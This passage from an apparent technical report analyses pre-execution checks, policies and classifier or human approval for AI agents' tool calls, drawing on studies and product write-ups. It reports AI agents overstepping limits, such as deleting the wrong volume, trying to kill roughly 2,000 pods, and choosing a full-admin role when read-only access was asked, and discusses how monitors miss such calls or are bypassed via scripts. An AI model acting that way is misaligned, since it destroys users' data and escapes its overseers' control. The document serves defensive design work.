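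The cost of waiting can reverse the result. If an outage costs $1,000 a minute, the agent's call would fix it, and a reviewer needs ten minutes to respond, then c is about $10,000. That exceeds the expected loss of $1,000, so the call should run unless p is above 2%. It may well be above 2%, because people and agents are likely to be working from incomplete information during a crisis. A company should decide in advance who can approve calls quickly during an outage.

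The same reasoning applies to a check whose refusals are usually wrong. One of the checks that Reddy and colleagues audited was right in only 5% of its refusals, or one in 20. If each refusal costs $5, that check costs $100 for every forbidden action it stops. That is worth paying to protect a database, but not to prevent an action that costs $50 to reverse.

Measurements of real checks are encouraging but limited. Yuan and colleagues report that their check wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. If each false alarm cost $5, the average would be 6 cents per harmless call. All six were legitimate database queries with an "or" condition, which resembles a known attack. However, the harmless calls were operations such as queries, file reads and text processing, so the result gives little indication of how often the check would refuse a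 legitimate deletion. The check also blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but Yuan and colleagues had assembled these from known techniques and included no category for mistaken deletions.

The formula also leaves out how people react to frequent false alarms. They may switch the check off or give the agent a way around it, and then the second premise fails. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection to be easy enough that people would apply it routinely and correctly.

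### Harness, gateway or API

The agent chooses the wrong volume during its conversation with the user, and the provider then destroys the data. The risk appears at both points, so the advice engineers often give, to put a check near the risk, doesn't settle where the check should go. A company can put it in the harness, in a gateway between the harness and the tools, or in the system's API, and the check would have different information in each place.

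| Place | User's task | Live state | What goes around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The full conversation | Earlier tool results, plus anything the check looks up | Scripts started from the shell, other programs, tools that run on the model vendor's servers |
| Gateway | The call and who made it; the request only if the harness forwards it | The gateway's own inventory or lookups | Direct requests to the provider with another key |
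| System's own API | Normally nothing beyond the request and its credential | The object itself, with its current tags and attachments | Other ways into the same data, such as a command inside the database that erases its tables |

A check closer to the effect is harder to avoid and can have more information about the object, but it has less about what the user wanted. A check in the harness can read "remove the old test database" but may have only an outdated list of volumes. A check at AWS can find that vol-42 has a production tag, but it doesn't receive the user's message. A gateway is a compromise between the two. The one in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* sends information about the agent, the user, the tool, its arguments and the session to a separate program that applies the policy. This is more than AWS receives, but it may not include the conversation.

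Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that some functions in a computer network can be complete and correct only with the help of the application at the ends of a connection. Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network can check each piece in transit, but the disk or the copying program may still corrupt the file, so only comparing the final copy with the original catches errors from every cause.

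"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network failure at MIT. The network verified data on each hop between gateways, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But nothing checked the data while it was being copied inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes it copied. Over time this corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

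A mistaken tool call can pass through a system in much the same way. The user means vol-41, the model writes vol-42, and every later component passes on vol-42 unchanged. The harness checks that the call is valid and AWS checks the key, so neither stops the deletion. To catch the error, something has to compare what the user meant with the object AWS is about to delete.

By itself, the end-to-end argument favours a check close to the user. Saltzer and colleagues warn that lower layers may lack the information to do a job efficiently. Complete mediation favours a check close to the data, where fewer requests can avoid it. Jerome Saltzer co-wrote both papers, and they don't contradict each other, because in 1984 he and his colleagues also accepted low-level mechanisms that serve a different purpose. They considered it complementary for an application to encrypt its own messages for its users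 and for the network to encrypt all traffic so that a misbehaving program can't send out readable data.

Where a function belongs also depends on trust, as Moors stresses in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*. An application that copies a file can reasonably be trusted to judge whether the file arrived intact. With an agent, one end of the connection contains the model whose mistakes the check is supposed to catch, so the check belongs near the conversation but outside the model.

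Designers can reduce the tension by moving information between layers. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks the system calls (requests to the operating system) that a tool makes while it runs. Before the tool starts, the harness sends the checker the tool's description and the model response that led to the call. If the tool then tries to read a file or open a connection that doesn't fit this information, the checker can deny the request, and the tool receives an ordinary permission error. This would cover a script whose contents a check on the shell command can't inspect. However, the checker relies partly on the model's own account of what it is doing, so if that account is mistaken, the checker receives the same mistake.

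System calls also reveal little about cloud resources. Ji and colleagues recommend monitoring system calls as a last defence that doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation, and this suits local operations such as deleting a folder. A call to delete vol-42, however, normally appears at this level as an encrypted connection to AWS, with no readable volume ID. A monitor could block all connections to AWS, but it would have trouble allowing the deletion of one volume while refusing that of another.

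A check in the harness can also look up the volume's current tags in AWS before it decides. It then has both the request and the state of the volume, though that state may change before the call runs. For irreversible operations, it makes sense to use two checks, one in the harness or gateway that compares the call with the task, and a simpler one in the provider's API that refuses certain operations regardless of the reason for them.

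### The objection that this is ordinary access control

Much of this resembles existing cloud permissions. AWS already checks each request against its rules. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, largely accept the similarity. They write that existing authorisation systems can evaluate requests down to their exact parameters, and that a company could build the proposed scheme from existing policy languages.

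The objection is right about the machinery, but an ordinary permission settles only whether a credential may delete a volume, and the answer stays the same until someone changes it. An agent that cleans up old volumes all year needs a credential that covers many of them. A tool-call check can test whether today's task calls for deleting this volume. In Wu and colleagues' design, approval produces a grant that works once, for one exact action. In each of 100 trials of a prototype for money transfers, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. The prototype shows that software can enforce the rule, although it has not yet been tested in a production system.

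Agents also remove a safeguard that broad permissions often relied on, which was that someone could review the sequence of calls before granting access, as with a nightly script. Zhou and Zhang point out that conventional distributed systems fix the sequence in code, whereas an agent assembles it at run time from text that mixes instructions with outside material.

Saltzer and Schroeder excluded features that only prevent mistakes from their definition of protection, and they warned against claiming that such features provide security. By that standard, a check that an agent could avoid with a script isn't access control. Such a check might still have saved the DataTalks.Club database, because that agent proposed `terraform destroy` openly. A company should judge a check against accidents and against attackers separately, and shouldn't take success at preventing accidents as evidence that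 the check would stop an attacker.

The company should use a fixed permission where one is enough, because it is simpler than a separate check and harder to bypass. An agent that works only on staging should have a key that AWS accepts only for staging, so that `delete_volume("vol-42")` fails regardless of the check's result. The case for the check is strongest when the agent has legitimate work on both volumes, because its key must then give access to both.

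## How a tool-call check reaches a decision

A check between the agent and the system must reach a decision on each proposed call before the tool runs. It looks up facts about the call and compares them with a set of written rules called a policy. The comparison is usually simple, but getting current facts and writing correct rules are harder.

### The steps from call to verdict

The harness or gateway intercepts the call, so the tool can't start until the check has finished. The check then works through six steps:

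1. It puts the call into a standard form, with the operation, the arguments and the caller in fixed fields. An agent can request the same deletion through a dedicated tool or through the provider's command-line program, and one rule should cover both.
2. It resolves the target by finding the actual object behind the identifier.
3. It fetches the object's live state from the provider, such as its tags and whether a server is using it.
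4. It applies the policy to these facts.
5. It returns one of four verdicts. It can allow the call, refuse it, hold it for approval, or require a trial run, which lists the changes an operation would make without making them.
6. It records the call, the facts, the verdict and the reason.

In pseudocode:

```
function check(call):
    target = state = unknown
    try:
        op     = standard_form(call)
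        target = resolve(op)
        state  = read_live_state(target)
        verdict, reason = apply_policy(op, target, state)
    if any step fails:
        verdict, reason = REFUSE, "missing facts"
    record(call, target, state, verdict, reason)
    return verdict, reason
```

The airline checks that Reddy and colleagues tested are a very small version of this. Each is a function

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

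that contains no language model and changes nothing, so the same call in the same state always gets the same answer. One looks up a booking's fare, timing, insurance and flown segments before the agent may cancel it. Another rejects a change to any record that the agent hasn't read in the current session. After a rejection, the agent receives a structured reason instead of the tool's result and can try something else.

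AEGIS, the gateway by Yuan and colleagues, extracts all the text from a call's arguments and compares it with 22 patterns in seven categories, including database attacks and paths to stored credentials. It then applies the company's policies. The content of the arguments counts for more than the tool's name, so a harmless-sounding name doesn't lower the risk rating. If AEGIS can't extract all the text, it marks the call as suspicious.

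AEGIS runs calls that it rates as low or medium risk, blocks those that violate a policy, and holds high-risk ones for a person to review. During a hold, the agent stays paused while the software checks for the reviewer's answer every two seconds for up to five minutes.

For the record, AEGIS signs each log entry and links it to the one before:

hₙ = SHA-256(dataₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

SHA-256 is a standard function that computes a short fingerprint of any data, and ‖ means the two inputs are joined. If someone edits an old entry, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, so investigators can tell after an accident whether anyone has altered the log. The signatures don't show that the facts in the log were correct when they were recorded.

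### A policy for the two volumes

Suppose the company writes four rules for `delete_volume`, and the first one that matches decides:

```
1. environment is "production"                     -> REFUSE
2. environment is "staging", no server is using
   the volume, and a separate backup from today
   exists                                          -> ALLOW
3. environment is "staging", no server is using
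   the volume, and no such backup exists           -> HOLD
4. anything else                                   -> REFUSE
```

An agent cleaning up old volumes proposes three deletions. The third would delete vol-57, a disk that someone created by hand and never labelled.

| Step | vol-41 | vol-42 | vol-57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Detached disk with an old test database | Detached disk with customers' orders | Detached disk, contents unknown |
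| Environment label | staging | production | none |
| Separate backup from today | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Matching rule | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Verdict | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |

No rule permits deleting vol-57, so the check refuses the call by default. A shorter policy could have blocked the deletion of production volumes and allowed everything else. It would give the same verdicts for vol-41 and vol-42, but it would also allow the deletion of vol-57 and of any volume that an engineer had labelled "prod" instead of "production".

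Rule 1 is redundant for now, since without it a call targeting a production volume would reach rule 4 and get the same verdict. It is still worth having because it gives the agent a more useful reason for the refusal and will still apply if someone later adds a broad permission below it. If the company sometimes retires production disks, it can change rule 1's verdict from refuse to hold.

A check that refuses by default will block many safe actions if resources are poorly labelled. For example, if half of the company's volumes have no environment label, the check will block the deletion of any volume in that half. The company should count and label these volumes before it adopts this default.

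Some systems don't refuse an action when information is missing. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ECLoop, which holds a coding agent's edits until the agent has inspected the relevant code. If ECLoop can't connect one of its requirements to a specific piece of code, it drops the requirement. That is reasonable for edits that version control can reverse, but it would be a bad rule for deleting disks.

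Reading the live state also protects against a user who is wrong. In one of the airline tasks, the user gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Reddy and colleagues report that agents with the checks handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, while those without them did so in at most 1 of 16. The check used the booking record rather than the user's claims. The same approach would also protect against a user who sincerely believes that vol-42 holds the test database.

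### Commands whose text hides their effect

The example policy works because `delete_volume` has one meaning and one argument. A shell command is much harder to judge. The command that probably deleted SaaStr's records, `npm run db:push`, doesn't contain the word "delete".

A check that only searches for dangerous words will therefore miss some harmful commands and block some harmless ones, such as a search for the word "delete" in a manual. A later section covers how such checks performed on rebuilt incidents.

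The value of evidence beyond the text shows up in a related experiment. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, tested whether software could decide which third-party tools to admit to an agent's toolbox. They used eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones whose descriptions gave no sign of the added behaviour. Their rules received more evidence at each stage:

| Evidence available | Malicious tools rejected, of 8 | Harmless tools rejected, of 8 |
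|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 | 5 |
| Also the tool's requests to the operating system | 5 | 0 |
| Also its effects in a trial with simulated services | 6 | 0 |
| Also its source code | 7 | 2 |

With descriptions alone, the decisions were no better than chance. The trial with simulated services gave the best overall result, with 14 of 16 tools classified correctly. Source code revealed one more malicious tool, but it also revealed that some harmless administrative tools could do dangerous things, and the rules rejected two of those. From the second stage on, the rules also restricted every harmless tool they admitted, so the number of rejections understates the friction.

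Sixteen tools are too few to estimate rates reliably, and a tool with hidden malicious code differs from a legitimate command with a surprising effect. But both call for checking what the operation does instead of relying on its description.

For some commands, the check can require a trial run. When an agent proposes `terraform destroy`, the check can require a saved plan first and then apply the policy to every object in it. At DataTalks.Club, that plan would have listed the course platform. The trial run has to show what the command would change. AWS's DryRun option wouldn't be enough, because it tests only whether the caller has permission.

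Many commands have no trial mode. Someone can run them on a disposable copy of the system, but the copy may differ from production in a detail that matters, and a trial shows only some of what a program can do. For everything else, the check again refuses by default. The company can permit a short list of commands with known effects, such as listing files, and hold the rest. If agents often need to delete volumes, a dedicated `delete_volume` tool is better than a shell because the check can interpret its calls.

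### Changes between the check and the execution

A check bases its decision on facts from one moment, and the tool runs a little later. Suppose the check reads at 10:00:00 that vol-41 belongs to staging and allows the deletion. At 10:00:01 a colleague copies live orders to vol-41 and relabels it as production. The deletion runs at 10:00:02, and the company loses the orders even though every rule was correct and every fact was true at the time of the check.

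Infrastructure can change between the check and the execution of the call, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The gap grows when the check holds a call for a person's approval, which may take minutes or hours.

There is little research on the problem in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey published in July 2026, lists only two papers on it.

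*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) concerns agents in general. A second study found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between the time an agent plans a click and the time it clicks.

Lilienthal and Hong took 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks from an existing benchmark. They judged by hand that 56 could go wrong if something changed between the agent reading a record and acting on it. Then they tried three remedies. Rewriting the user's prompt reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic detector, which relied on the tools' descriptions, found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the agent's plans. The third remedy combined the reading and the action in one tool, which removed the need for a reasoning step between them.

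With all three in place, the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, and the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The drop in vulnerable runs is weak evidence, because it amounts to only about three tasks if each task ran once. The shorter gap is a clearer result, though the gap did not close completely. The study measured exposure to the problem, not actual damage.

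A company can reduce the risk by tying each approval to one exact plan. The check computes a fingerprint of the complete call, the target and the facts behind the verdict, for example:

(delete_volume, vol-41, staging, detached, backup at 02:00)

The approval applies only to that fingerprint. Just before the tool runs, the harness looks up the facts again and computes a new fingerprint. If the two differ, the approval is void and the check starts again. In the example, the colleague's new label would change the fingerprint and stop the deletion. The approval should also expire and work only once, like the single-use grants that Wu and colleagues built for money transfers.

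A saved plan serves a similar purpose for a Terraform command. If Grigorev had approved one, his approval would have covered a specific list of objects.

The fingerprint reveals changes only to the facts it includes. If the colleague copies the orders to vol-41 but forgets to change the label, the two fingerprints match and the deletion goes ahead. A short gap also remains between the last lookup and the deletion. Only the provider can close it, by testing the condition and deleting the volume in a single step.

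### Permitted calls that do harm together

Under the example policy, the agent may delete vol-41 because a backup from today exists. Suppose another rule lets agents delete backups of volumes that no longer exist, since such backups are usually clutter. The agent deletes vol-41 and then its backup. The policy permits both calls, but together they remove the last copy of the data.

A check can catch this if its rules cover sequences. Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, developed, keeps a list of the agent's earlier calls, their results and the relevant state at the time. Its rule language has terms such as Before, After and Forall. In that style, a rule that requires a backup before each deletion looks like this:

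```
Before(delete_volume(id = v), True,
       create_backup(id = w), v == w)
```

The rule requires the agent to call `create_backup` for volume v before deleting v. `True` means the rule applies to every v. A further condition can require that the backup succeeded.

Agent-C translates the rules and the history into logical formulas, and a program called a solver tests whether they are consistent. Agent-C rejects a call only if no later sequence of calls could still satisfy the rules. It can discard the faulty part of a call while an open model is writing it, but with a closed model it has to request a new call.

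Some rules require a later action. For example, an agent that detaches a production disk might have to reattach it. Agent-C can detect at the end of the run that the disk is still detached and report an error, but it can't make the agent reattach it.

ToolGuardian's rules cover combinations of data and effects. In one case, an agent queries a database and then updates a GitHub project. Each tool is acceptable on its own, but ToolGuardian denies the sequence because database records would flow to an outside service. Ravindran and Deochake tested 12 single calls and 8 longer workflows. When they removed the combination rules from a hand-coded version of the policy, it still gave the correct decision on all 12 single calls but wrongly allowed 4 of the 8 workflows.

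Those workflows were short. Over a long task, harm may build up through many small steps, such as the repeated cuts in capacity described earlier, or through a file that one call writes and another reads much later. A history of one agent's run also omits what other agents and people have done. In the backup example, a second agent might delete the backup the next day. Checking live state is sometimes simpler. Before an agent deletes any backup, the check can look up whether the original volume still exists and hold the call if it doesn't. This needs no history and works no matter who deleted the volume.

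### A policy that is itself wrong

Fixed rules give consistent verdicts, but Ravindran and Deochake note that "determinism is not the same as correctness". A wrong rule gives the same wrong verdict every time.

Reddy and colleagues saw this when they tried their approach on retail tasks. The shop's tools already refused forbidden changes, so extra checks had little to add. One faulty check blocked agents that had corrected an earlier error, although the tool would have accepted the new call. Successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64. A drop that small could be due to chance, but the researchers attribute most of it to the faulty check.

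A rule that permits too much is harder to notice than one that refuses too much, as Saltzer and Schroeder warned. In Agent-C's tests, for example, agents followed the policies in 100% of runs, but Kamath and colleagues had encoded those policies themselves. The score would still have been 100% if the original policy had left out an important case.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the retail rules from the ordinary-language policy. A small agent scored the same with these rules as with the handwritten ones, although the generated rules included some unnecessary conditions. Generating rules this way could save a lot of work, but this was a single test on a clear policy document. A company's rules about its servers may be scattered across several documents or exist only in engineers' heads.

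Ravindran and Deochake recommend scenarios written by people who didn't write the rules, as well as mutation tests. In a mutation test, an engineer deliberately damages a rule to see whether any test fails. In the example policy, the engineer could remove the staging condition from rule 2, and the check would then allow the deletion of vol-57. If every test still passes, the company has no test for unlabelled volumes.

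Before enforcing a new policy, the company can apply it to last month's calls in the check's log and see which ones it would have refused. This quickly reveals rules that are too strict, but is less likely to reveal rules that are too loose, because last month's calls may not have included a dangerous one.

### What the tests measured

The four research systems differ in what their rules can express, and their results aren't directly comparable.

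| System | What its rules can use | Who designed the test | Harm prevented | Wrong refusals | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS (Yuan and colleagues) | Text patterns and limits on arguments | Its authors, from known attack techniques | 48 of 48 attacks | 6 of 500 harmless calls | Median 8.3 ms per call |
| Agent-C (Kamath and colleagues) | Order of calls, plus lookups of state | Public benchmark for ordinary tasks; its authors for 34 adversarial ones | No harmful task completed | Not reported | 480 s per ordinary task, compared with 333 s without it |
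| ToolGuardian (Ravindran and Deochake) | Combinations of data, effects and task permissions | Its authors, alongside the rules | All harmful scenarios among 20 | None among the same 20 | Described as negligible |
| Airline checks (Reddy and colleagues) | One call and the current database | Public benchmark; the authors wrote the checks from its policy | No overall rate | 63 of 320 refusals | No added model calls; no time given |

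AEGIS stopped 1.2% of harmless calls, whereas about 20% of the airline checks' refusals were wrong. These rates have different denominators (harmless calls and refusals), so a single system could have both if most calls were harmless and it rarely refused calls.

ToolGuardian's perfect score is weak evidence that it avoids wrong refusals. The reported scores imply that 14 of the 20 scenarios were harmful, so it could have wrongly refused only six. Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the result mainly shows that the software implements the rules as intended. A language model given the same facts and full instructions also scored 20 out of 20, but it scored 15 without the explicit rules and the table of risky combinations.

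Agent-C's adversarial results are more informative because they include a comparison. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful goal in 29% of the retail cases and 12% of the airline cases, even though its instructions contained the policy. With Agent-C, it completed none. Agent-C's delay figure comes from tests with a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, and covers whole conversations, while AEGIS's 8.3 milliseconds covers one call on a local installation. Neither figure is a good estimate for a check that has to query a cloud provider about a volume each time it runs.

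The airline study is the most interesting of the four for a company worried about lost productivity, because its checks raised the task completion rate. With gpt-4o-mini, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% of 250 runs. A repeat with 750 runs per condition showed almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

The likely reason is that a forbidden change, such as cancelling the wrong booking, makes the task impossible to complete, whereas a refusal lets the agent try again. The results support this. On the 26 tasks where a check intervened, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could easily be chance. But on one task the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five times.

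The table's figure for wrong refusals covers five candidate checks, of which the main experiment used four. Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to the check on cancellations. Yet removing it from the set of five lowered success by only 2 points, so how much it contributed is uncertain. Removing any one of the others raised success by 3 to 6 points. Differences of this size may be noise, but they are a reason to test each check separately and drop those that don't help.

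The gain may have other explanations. The researchers wrote the checks for the same tasks they tested them on, and when they repeated the experiment, they changed the random seeds but not the tasks. The reason given with each refusal may have helped the agent as much as the refusal did. The researchers also didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. For the newer gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 21 points.

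ECLoop produced a similar benefit in software repair. Xu and colleagues tested it on 500 bug-fixing tasks from a public benchmark, with two models and two harnesses. Success rose by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points, and the agents used up to 12.1% less text, apparently because they spent less time on unsupported fixes. Neither study involved cloud infrastructure, but both show that stopping an agent at the right moment can help it finish its work, so a safety check doesn't necessarily reduce productivity.

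### A commercial example from AWS

Companies can already build such a check with commercial products. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* explains how to do this with Strands, a toolkit for building agents, and Bedrock Guardrails, a service that screens text for personal data, unwanted content and forbidden topics.

Strands lets developers attach a hook, a piece of code that runs automatically at a certain point. In AWS's example, a hook sends text from the call's arguments to Guardrails just before the tool runs. If Guardrails flags the text, the hook cancels the call, and the agent receives the message "This request was blocked by a safety guardrail." Developers can use different settings for different tools. Two more hooks screen the user's message and the tool's output.

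As published, this example wouldn't protect the customers' orders, because the text "vol-42" contains no personal data or forbidden topic. The sample code can intercept and refuse a call, but it doesn't look up what the identifier refers to or check that resource's live state. It also doesn't examine every kind of argument, so it isn't a complete check.

The hook is still in the right place for such a check because it receives the tool's name and arguments and can cancel the call. AWS suggests adding fixed checks there, partly because they are faster than asking a model. A developer could have the hook look up the volume's tags and apply the four rules from the example. AWS's post gives no figures for blocked calls, wrong refusals or delay, so the company would have to measure these itself. Replacing the standard message with a specific one, such as "vol-42 is a production volume", would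 also help an agent that has confused two volumes correct its mistake.

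## Approval by people and by classifier models

A fixed policy can block every deletion of a production volume, but it can't determine whether "clean up the old stuff" covers vol-41. When the decision depends on what the user meant, a company can ask a person to approve the call, or have a second model, called a classifier, decide based on the request and the call.

The main weakness of asking people is approval fatigue, in which someone who faces a stream of mostly harmless prompts stops reading them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical checks, one that sends a reviewer five calls a day and one that sends 500. The second reviewer is more likely to miss a dangerous call, because the routine prompts have used up the attention needed to catch it.

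Some users respond by switching approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31 reports, the prompt gave too little information. It might show `python3 setup.py` but not what the script would do to the user's files.

Reviewing an agent's code carefully doesn't seem to keep developers from approving its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample wasn't representative.

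### How auto mode and Auto-review decide

Claude Code's auto mode lets read-only tools and edits inside the project folder run without review. Most other calls, including shell commands, go to the classifier, which works in two stages. The first quickly decides whether to allow a call and favours blocking. The second reasons more carefully about the calls the first flagged. The default rules block more than twenty kinds of action, such as mass deletion of cloud storage and changes to jobs that the agent didn't create.

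The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the tools' output. Anthropic removed the agent's messages so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad action, and removed the tools' output because it can contain planted instructions. In the two-volume example, even if the agent has listed the volumes and their labels, the classifier receives only "remove the old test database" and `delete_volume("vol-42")`, which don't show that vol-42 holds the orders. It might block the call because the user never named a volume, but it would have the same reason to block a call that deletes the correct volume.

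OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. By default, Codex runs in a sandbox where it can read files, edit within a set folder and run local commands, but has no network access. When a task requires going outside the sandbox, a separate Codex agent, instead of the user, decides whether to allow it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says this reviewer normally receives relevant tool output and can look things up for itself, though it rarely does. The reviewer could therefore learn from the list that vol-42 is a production volume, but it could also read text planted in the output.

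Auto-review examines only requests to cross the boundary. A call to a cloud provider needs the network, so under the default settings it goes to the reviewer, but it runs without review if the company has already permitted that command. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with `python`. Auto mode suspends permissions this broad while it is running.

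Claude Code and Codex both give the agent a reason for each refusal, so that it can look for a safer way to finish. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews.

Trębacz and colleagues draw on 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use to illustrate how much auto-review reduces interruptions. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. Without auto-review, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way in four of those seven cases and asked the user in three, so people faced three interruptions instead of 720.

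### The study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of the two methods when it announced that auto mode would become the default on most plans. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, but never ran the command.

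The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The drop from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, although people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could account for part of the drop. But fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fewer prompts alone wouldn't have made them good reviewers.

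Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people refused only six that auto mode allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either the person or the classifier stops a command, the two together catch 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier raises the detection rate by only about half a percentage point.

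The gain was even smaller than expected from the testers' low detection rate. If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, the testers would have refused 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 16, but they refused only six. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for the testers to catch too.

The result also depends on how a company combines the layers. If the classifier only flags commands and a person makes the final decision, a command is stopped only when the classifier flags it and the person rejects it, which happened in 137 cases, or 13.0%. People would probably review flagged commands more carefully, so the true figure should be higher. Still, letting a hurried person overrule the classifier could lose most of the classifier's benefit.

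Another experiment supports this concern. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. In one group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved those seven 46.1% of the time. If the model had blocked the ten actions instead of referring them, it would have stopped all seven, along with three that the task required.

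The products handle overrides differently. A Codex user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry and may refuse it again. In auto mode, the classifier never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks for them, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

A second layer of review is worth its cost only if it catches enough of the mistakes that the first layer misses. In the earlier cost example, each unreviewed deletion carried an expected loss of $1,000 and a review cost $5. A classifier that catches 89% of mistakes reduces the expected loss to about $110. A person who approves quickly and catches six in 116 of the remaining mistakes saves another $5.70, which barely covers the review, so this second layer is close to worthless even for an irreversible deletion. A careful reviewer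 who caught half of the remaining mistakes would save $55, which could be many times the cost of the review.

### How far to trust the study

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in a result that favored auto mode. The workplace was also artificial, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted a database. An engineer whose company depended on that database might read the prompt more carefully. But people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and a real engineer may have a deadline. The error could therefore go in either direction, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss.

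The headline comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's tests from March 2026 included harmless calls too, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of those in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by the company's employees. It also missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

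In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

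Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

### Evidence from ordinary use

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. Auto-review doesn't get tired, yet it approves about 99% of the requests it receives. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals can come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so they don't necessarily mean that people trust the agent more.

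Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

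These percentages don't measure the risk of an ordinary session, because they depend on how many sessions were flagged in each mode. Suppose 1,000 sessions in each mode include six with serious harm, and all six are flagged. If the safety systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, the rates are 6 ÷ 95 = 6.3% and 6 ÷ 250 = 2.4%, even though both modes had the same number of seriously harmful sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The grading model may also have made mistakes. The field data are consistent with the experiment but would be poor evidence without it.

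Anthropic gives more concrete examples from its own offices. In one, Claude tried to kill processes on roughly 2,000 pods, which are units of running software, and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier stopped both. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the classifier succeeds, but similar actions have taken down production systems elsewhere.

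### Tests with ambiguous instructions

The dangerous commands in the August study were meant to be clearly dangerous. An agent that confuses two volumes makes a call that looks routine, and classifiers do much worse on such calls.

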